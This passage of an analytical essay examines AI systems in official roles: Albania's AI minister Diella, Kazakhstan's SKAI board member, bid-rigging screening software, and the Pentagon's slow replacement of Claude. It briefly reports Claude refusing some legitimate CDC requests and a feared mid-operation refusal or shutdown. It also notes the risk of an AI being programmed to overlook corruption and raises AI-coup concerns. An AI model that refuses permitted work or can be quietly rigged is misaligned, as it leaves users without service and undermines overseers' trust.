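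People who control the system can also change it. A *New York Times* report, republished by Alfapress, raised the possibility that someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption or give it inaccurate data. Nobody has accused AKSHI's staff of doing this to Diella. But if the agency ran all of Albania's tenders through Diella, a criminal group with influence over a few of the agency's managers would have far more to gain than it had from 19 contracts.

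### Software that flags suspicious tenders

AI can still help fight corruption in procurement without being made a minister, as it has in Brazil and Ukraine. Brazil's federal auditors use a program called Alice, which reads new tender notices every day and alerts them to possible problems, often before the government has signed a contract. In Ukraine, the anti-corruption group Transparency International trained a program on experts' judgments of several thousand tenders. The program looked for similar problems in the procurement system's public records, and volunteers and campaigners followed up its warnings.

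Some of these programs look for patterns in the bids. When companies secretly agree who will win, the losers often submit prices that are close together and safely above the winner's. In an invented example, five competing companies might bid 100, 104, 109, 115 and 122, while a cartel might bid 115, 121, 122, 122 and 123. The standard deviation divided by the average, a common measure of spread, is 8% for the honest bids but less than 3% for the rigged ones. The gap between the cartel's two lowest bids is also unusual, because it is several times larger than the gaps among the losing bids.

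In *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels* (2019), the economists Martin Huber and David Imhof tested this approach on Swiss construction tenders. Their programs correctly classified more than 80% of the tenders as rigged or honest. A person reading one tender at a time would struggle to do this, and a cartel can't easily avoid detection without making its losing bids more varied and harder to coordinate.

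A flagged tender may still be honest, however. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 tenders are rigged, and the software is right about 80% of the rigged ones and 80% of the honest ones. It flags 80 rigged tenders and 180 honest ones, so fewer than a third of its warnings are correct. But auditors who checked 260 tenders at random would expect to find only 26 rigged ones, so the software makes them about three times as productive, provided there are enough of them to investigate its warnings.

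It might have helped at AKSHI too. Tirana Times reports that companies that won its contracts tended to make very high profits relative to their revenue, and a program could easily check for this. It could also flag repeated withdrawals of complaints, another warning sign. But AKSHI treated some of the tenders as state secrets, so outsiders could not have checked them this way. A program also could not have found some of the most important evidence. The Albanian Mechanism reports in *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* that prosecutors have videos, recorded by Agasi in his own office, of meetings with Karçanaj and the other businessman.

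Screening software also needs much less power than Rama promised Diella. Whoever controls a screening program can hide a suspicious tender from auditors, or waste their time on honest ones, but can't award a contract. Several organisations can run different programs on the same data, so if a group corrupted one program, the others could still expose it. Final decisions can't be checked this way, because a government can't let several ministers decide the same contract differently.

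### An AI vote at a $96 billion fund

SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, has a stronger formal position than Diella. Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, with about $96 billion in assets. On 2 October 2025, it presented SKAI to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev as an independent voting member of its board of directors. Marabai reports in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance decisions.

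SKAI uses Alem LLM, a language model developed in Kazakhstan. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) explains that SKAI analyses regulations, the fund's internal documents, and board decisions going back to 2008. It runs on a supercomputer at Kazakhtelecom, a telecommunications company in the fund's portfolio, so the data doesn't leave the country. This also means a foreign supplier or government can't easily switch SKAI off, the way the US government did with two of Anthropic's models.

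In August 2026, the fund's website listed seven people on the board besides SKAI. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov was the chair, and the others were an economic adviser to the president, the fund's chief executive Nurlan Zhakupov, and four independent directors. If the board decides by simple majority, SKAI's vote can change the result only when the seven people split four to three. Such a close vote on an important matter seems unlikely because the prime minister and the president's adviser are both on the board.

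SKAI could have more influence through the information it gives the other directors. At its first meeting, in late 2025, it reported that the fund's companies had increased their purchases from Kazakh producers by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge. It predicted that purchases would greatly exceed the annual plan, partly because of a deal for locomotives. These figures come from the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), which also claims that SKAI's accuracy and independence "significantly reduce the influence of human factors".

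The same account almost certainly contains a mistake. It lists 7,227 contracts with 497 producers for the first nine months of 2025, but 414 contracts with 516 producers for the same months of 2024. There should be at least as many contracts as producers. SKAI may have made the error, or someone may have introduced it while preparing the announcement. A reader can't tell which, and the directors might not be able to either if they had only SKAI's summary.

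The government's account of the meeting mentions no vote by SKAI. Kazpravda.kz's *Олжас Бектенов провел заседание Совета директоров «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026), an account of another board meeting in August 2026, says that Zhakupov presented the fund's results and its purchases from Kazakh producers, and doesn't mention SKAI. So it isn't clear whether SKAI has ever cast a vote, or whether the directors would have to explain ignoring its advice.

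### Arrests at the fund

On 11 November 2026, Kazakhstan's National Security Committee detained Zhakupov and the head of the national railway on suspicion of corruption. In a statement reproduced in 365info.kz's *КНБ официально заявил о задержании руководителей АО «Самрук-Қазына» и АО «НК «КТЖ»* (2026), the committee gave no details of the alleged crime and said the law forbids disclosing more about the investigation. Nothing published so far connects the case with SKAI, which Zhakupov had presented the year before as "a quantum leap" in which technology and people would make decisions together.

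Forbes.kz's *Почему нужно изменить управление фондом «Самрук-Казына»* (2026) reports that some analysts think the arrests mainly damage the fund's reputation, while others think they point to deeper problems in how it is governed, including its interference in the companies it owns.

Tokayev seems to agree that the problems are deep. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that on 1 December he criticised ineffective boards of directors and a conflict of interest in the fund's purchasing. The fund writes its own procurement rules, does the buying, and checks whether it has followed them. Deals between the fund's own companies make up 57% of its purchases without competition.

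Nobody outside the investigation knows what happened, when, or what SKAI could see, so it would be unfair to conclude that SKAI failed to detect corruption. But a director can examine only the information that reaches the board, and much of that comes from the managers the board is supposed to supervise. A suspicious human director could call a supplier, visit a building site or resign publicly, whereas SKAI reads documents the fund has uploaded, on a computer owned by one of the fund's companies. An outside auditor with the power to demand bank records would probably have a better chance of finding a bribe.

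Kazakhstan's government owns Samruk-Kazyna and can change its board. It replaced Zhakupov by resolution 20 days after his arrest, and could presumably remove SKAI at least as quickly. The fund could also quietly change what SKAI does by altering its instructions or the documents it reads.

### Do the titles matter?

Neither country has handed over anything that it would struggle to take back.

| | Diella | SKAI |
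|---|---|---|
| Who controls the system | AKSHI, which reports to the prime minister | The fund, on a computer at one of its companies |
| Who can end its official role | The prime minister | The government |
| How long that would take | Probably a day | Probably days |
| What would remain | The officials who already evaluate tenders | Seven human directors |

This supports the view that both appointments are symbolic. If either system were removed, tenders and board meetings would continue much as before. Albania's AI minister, which answers questions about official forms, has very little power compared with the software that already bids large batteries into electricity markets.

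The appointments could still matter as precedents. The World Governments Summit in Dubai gave Diella an award in February 2026, choosing it from more than 1,500 entries, so other governments have heard of it. Danielsson expects central banks to give AI more authority as it proves itself on easier work, but Albania and Kazakhstan gave AI titles first. A later Albanian government could let Diella make real decisions, and it might face less opposition because the country would already have had an AI minister for years. The investigation of AKSHI may have the opposite effect by making voters less willing to believe another promise of an incorruptible AI. The decree that made Rama responsible for Diella is also a fairly good precedent, because it keeps a person accountable for whatever Diella does.

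If Diella ever gets the job that Rama described, the larger concern will be the power of the people who run it. When many public bodies evaluate their own tenders, a company that wants to cheat has to find someone to bribe in each of them. If one system evaluated every tender, the company would need to bribe only someone who could change it, and a prime minister could use the system to keep contracts from opponents' businesses. Centralising the work does help honest governments, because a few administrators are easier to watch than thousands of officials. But those administrators need independent oversight, and AKSHI reports to the prime minister.

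The Albanian government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable. An independent office could audit them by choosing some tenders at random and having people score them again without seeing Diella's results. If someone had altered the scores in 20 tenders, checking 5% of all tenders would give a 64% chance of catching at least one of them, and checking 10% would give an 88% chance. These checks would not reveal requirements that an official had written to suit one company, so auditors would have to examine the requirements separately. Rescoring tenders would also keep people able to do the work if the government ever had to switch Diella off.

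## The Pentagon's attempt to replace Claude

Albania could probably remove Diella in a day because no public service depends on it. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, took about seven months to stop using Claude after the president ordered it to. Court records and officials' statements document most of that process.

### What Claude did for the military

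US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to get through the Pentagon's approvals for classified networks. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks. Staff used it through other companies' products, especially Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines military intelligence.

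TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* reports that Claude summarised long documents for analysts, organised logistics data and looked for gaps in military supplies. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026, in Chinese), which summarises BBC reporting, adds that Claude helped sort satellite and drone images and identify possible targets. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, and that it was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Replacing AI that has direct control may therefore take longer than seven months.

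Anthropic had little control over the copies of Claude on military networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't see what military users ask, change an installed model or shut it down. Most commercial customers reach Claude over the internet, so Anthropic could withdraw two models from everyone in June 2026. It couldn't have withdrawn the Pentagon's installed models that way, and could only refuse to supply newer models or train them to behave differently.

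### From a contract dispute to a ban

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for staff. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike.

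On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

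Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to stop. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

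The formal designation followed in early March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Fortune (2026) described the designation as unprecedented. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the official notice, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close", but they never reached an agreement.

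### Why a new model wasn't enough

A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models is simple. Installing one takes minutes. Most of the delay came from the work surrounding the installation.

The replacement first needed approval for classified networks. Whenever the Pentagon wants to use a new model, including a new version of Claude, Pentagon staff and cloud companies test the model's security and the quality of its work. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and with established baselines. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months.

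Staff and contractors had also built tools and routines around Claude, and they had to change each one separately. Several trade associations told the California court that their members had to re-engineer products they sold to the military. Some weren't sure what the rules required if Claude had merely helped write part of a product.

Users also had to adjust, because they had learned through trial and error which questions Claude handled badly and which answers needed checking. Kahn worries that people will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The heaviest users have the most to relearn because they built the most elaborate routines.

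The Pentagon's move away from Claude began slowly. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), published on 17 March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran. In June the department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

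Organisations that relied less on Claude, or had simpler approval procedures, moved much faster.

| Organisation | What happened after the order of 27 February |
|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude the same day |
| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models within about a week |
| Ten start-ups with defence contracts | Began replacing Claude within days |
| Pentagon | Stopped using Claude after about seven months |

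The start-ups in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* had a strong reason to drop Claude quickly, since they could have lost their main customer.

### The Pentagon missed its deadline

Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of the move, according to MeriTalk. On 10 September he put the figure at about 90% and expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026, in Spanish).

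The president's six-month deadline fell on 27 August and the 180-day deadline a few days later, so the Pentagon was about five weeks late. MeriTalk gives a later deadline of 29 September, which the Pentagon seems to have missed by only a few days. The last third of the work took about as long as the first two-thirds, possibly because teams left the hardest systems until last. 吳 reports that complicated integration caused the delay.

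Accounts of the final months conflict. Michael said in September that all the work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago", but several people told the BBC that the military still used Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. Both could be right if the military's uses of Claude were outside Maven. The official responsible for the transition gave the percentages but never explained how he measured them.

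It is hard to tell whether the replacements were as good as Claude. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Analysts cited in 吳's summary thought the military might lose some of what it had learned if it removed a mature tool and started again.

### Two courts and two laws

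The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, which reached opposite conclusions. One law, from 2010, concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military computer systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law |
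| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | California court | Ruled that the measures it had suspended were unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. appeals court | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could do this to an installed model. The government conceded that Claude posed no greater technical risk than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and said instead that it could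 no longer trust the company.

The D.C. appeals court gave the government's judgment more weight. In April, while the United States was fighting Iran, the court described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the majority held that the Pentagon had good grounds to consider continued use of Claude a security risk, and rejected the retaliation claim. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

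The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic. Michael had said this in a post on 3 September, a week after Lin's judgment, according to *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (Washington Examiner, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

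None of these decisions could have kept Claude in military systems. Lin said from the start that the Pentagon was free to change suppliers by lawful means, and the replacement work continued while her injunction was in force. The legal dispute was over the penalty. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

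### A company constraining a state

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to gain "veto power" over military operations. Michael said that existing law and policy already prevented the uses Anthropic feared, and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing" (Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026)). The Washington Examiner opinion column *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy* compared the restrictions to Boeing selling a fighter jet with a list of targets the buyer may not bomb.

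Amodei replied that the military makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address. The reliability argument is about whether the product works, and manufacturers often refuse to approve unsafe uses. The surveillance argument is more political, because it means a company would hold the government to a stricter standard than the law does.

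In practice, Anthropic had little power over the military. Its limits on how the military could use Claude existed only in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them or to know if someone had broken them. The military had used Claude under similar limits for about two years without calling those limits a security risk.

Michael described one demand that would have given Anthropic more power. He said the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone during an attack, so this requirement would justify much of the Pentagon's concern. Lin read Michael's account as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

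A supplier can also constrain its customers through training, without any access to the installed model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. It was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a military operation could be much more serious. Tests before installation should catch many of these refusals, but they can't cover every situation. Replacing Claude doesn't remove this risk, because OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models.

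### A state coercing a company

The government could have ended its contracts with Anthropic and bought other models. Instead, Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with the company. Lin found that the 2010 law gave him no authority to do so. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers asked it what the designation meant for them.

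A penalty of this size can influence companies that never face it themselves. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the appeals court's ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). A technology industry group also warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). Suppliers can still refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the ruling makes refusing much more expensive.

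Anthropic's competitors mostly yielded to the Pentagon. Lawfare reports that xAI quickly agreed to impose no restrictions on Grok. OpenAI announced limits that sounded like Anthropic's. But its published contract restricts autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and Hegseth can rewrite that policy.

People who fear an AI-enabled coup have reason to worry about the attempt to replace Claude, because a supplier that won't help with mass surveillance is one more obstacle for a would-be ruler. That obstacle disappears if a competitor will do the work. But Anthropic is unelected, and a company with more bargaining power might use it to protect its profits or its political friends. Legislators could address both concerns more legitimately by deciding what the military may do with AI and limiting how officials may punish a supplier that refuses.

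### Rival suppliers and a small lead

The Pentagon had the legal right to stop using Claude, and it managed to do so with consequences it considered bearable. This was a slow success by the standards of practical reversibility. Claude's installed copies kept working while the department prepared replacements. The transition would have gone much worse if Anthropic had been able to cut off access without notice, as it did to its commercial customers in June. European banks must plan how to leave a critical supplier before they need to, but the Pentagon did much of this work after the order.

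The case tests only whether an institution can replace one AI system with another. Nobody tried to run Maven without a language model, so it isn't known whether analysts could still do all the work themselves. Claude had been on classified networks for little more than a year at the height of the dispute. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much as four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil didn't allow users to build agents. Once agents do more of the department's work, removing them will probably take longer.

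OpenAI, Google and xAI already had defence contracts at the time of the ban, and xAI had received approval for classified work that same week. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within about a day of the ban. Without these companies, the Pentagon could not have counted on replacing Claude within months. Anthropic's security clearance alone had taken 18 months. A newcomer that began the same process in February 2026 would have finished in August 2027, unless the government sped it up.

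If there had been no other supplier, the conclusion that Anthropic had little power over the military would not hold either. The Pentagon would have had to accept Anthropic's restrictions, do without AI of this kind, or force Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. Hegseth threatened to use that law, which suggests he might have tried to compel the company. In that case, the lack of competitors would have led to more state coercion.

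No supplier had a decisive lead either. Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake even apart from the dispute, because the best model changes every month or so. If Claude had been far better than its rivals, the Pentagon could still have removed it in seven months, but its forces would have been worse off. It would then be wrong to conclude that the Pentagon could tolerate losing Claude, or that the government could punish Anthropic without seriously harming itself.

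The government's response to a newer Anthropic model suggests how much even a limited lead can matter. On 7 April, about five weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced Mythos and offered it for defending computer systems against hackers. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos around that time. Lin's injunction had suspended much of the ban by then, but it didn't require anyone to use Anthropic's products. If officials were willing to turn to a company they had just called a security risk for help with one kind of work, they would find it much harder to do without a company that led in everything, as in Cotra's scenario.
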